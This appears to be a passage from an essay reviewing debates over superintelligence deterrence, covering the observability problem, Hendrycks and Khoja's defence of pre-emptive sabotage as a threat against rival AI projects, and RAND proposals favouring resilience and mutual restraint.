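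AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. Spies who watch chips and data centres may miss a better algorithm, as many American officials did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. They may also mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and set off an unnecessary attack. Because each government would know that the other could make these mistakes, both would have a reason to strike early.

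Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge a pre-emptive strategy by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage happens before the rival wins, so the saboteur does not need a force that survives defeat, and the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line and expect the move from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They say poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

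Their first point is correct and answers several of the seven objections. It doesn't answer the argument about what the rival stands to lose, because a threat to stop a project must still be very likely to succeed if the rival would lose little by trying and failing. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even if sabotage did not stop a determined rival, it could be useful because it would slow the project, push the rival towards safer methods and reveal its intentions. Those benefits are real, but they come from sabotaging a rival that the threat has failed to deter. The reply about timing rests on forecasts, and the MIRI essay notes that others think automated research could move too fast for anyone to respond.

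Some RAND researchers prefer to make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. This lowers the gain from winning in the attacker's inequality. If the leader expected to gain 50 instead of 100, half as much damage would deter it at the same chance of retaliation, so fewer copies would have to survive.
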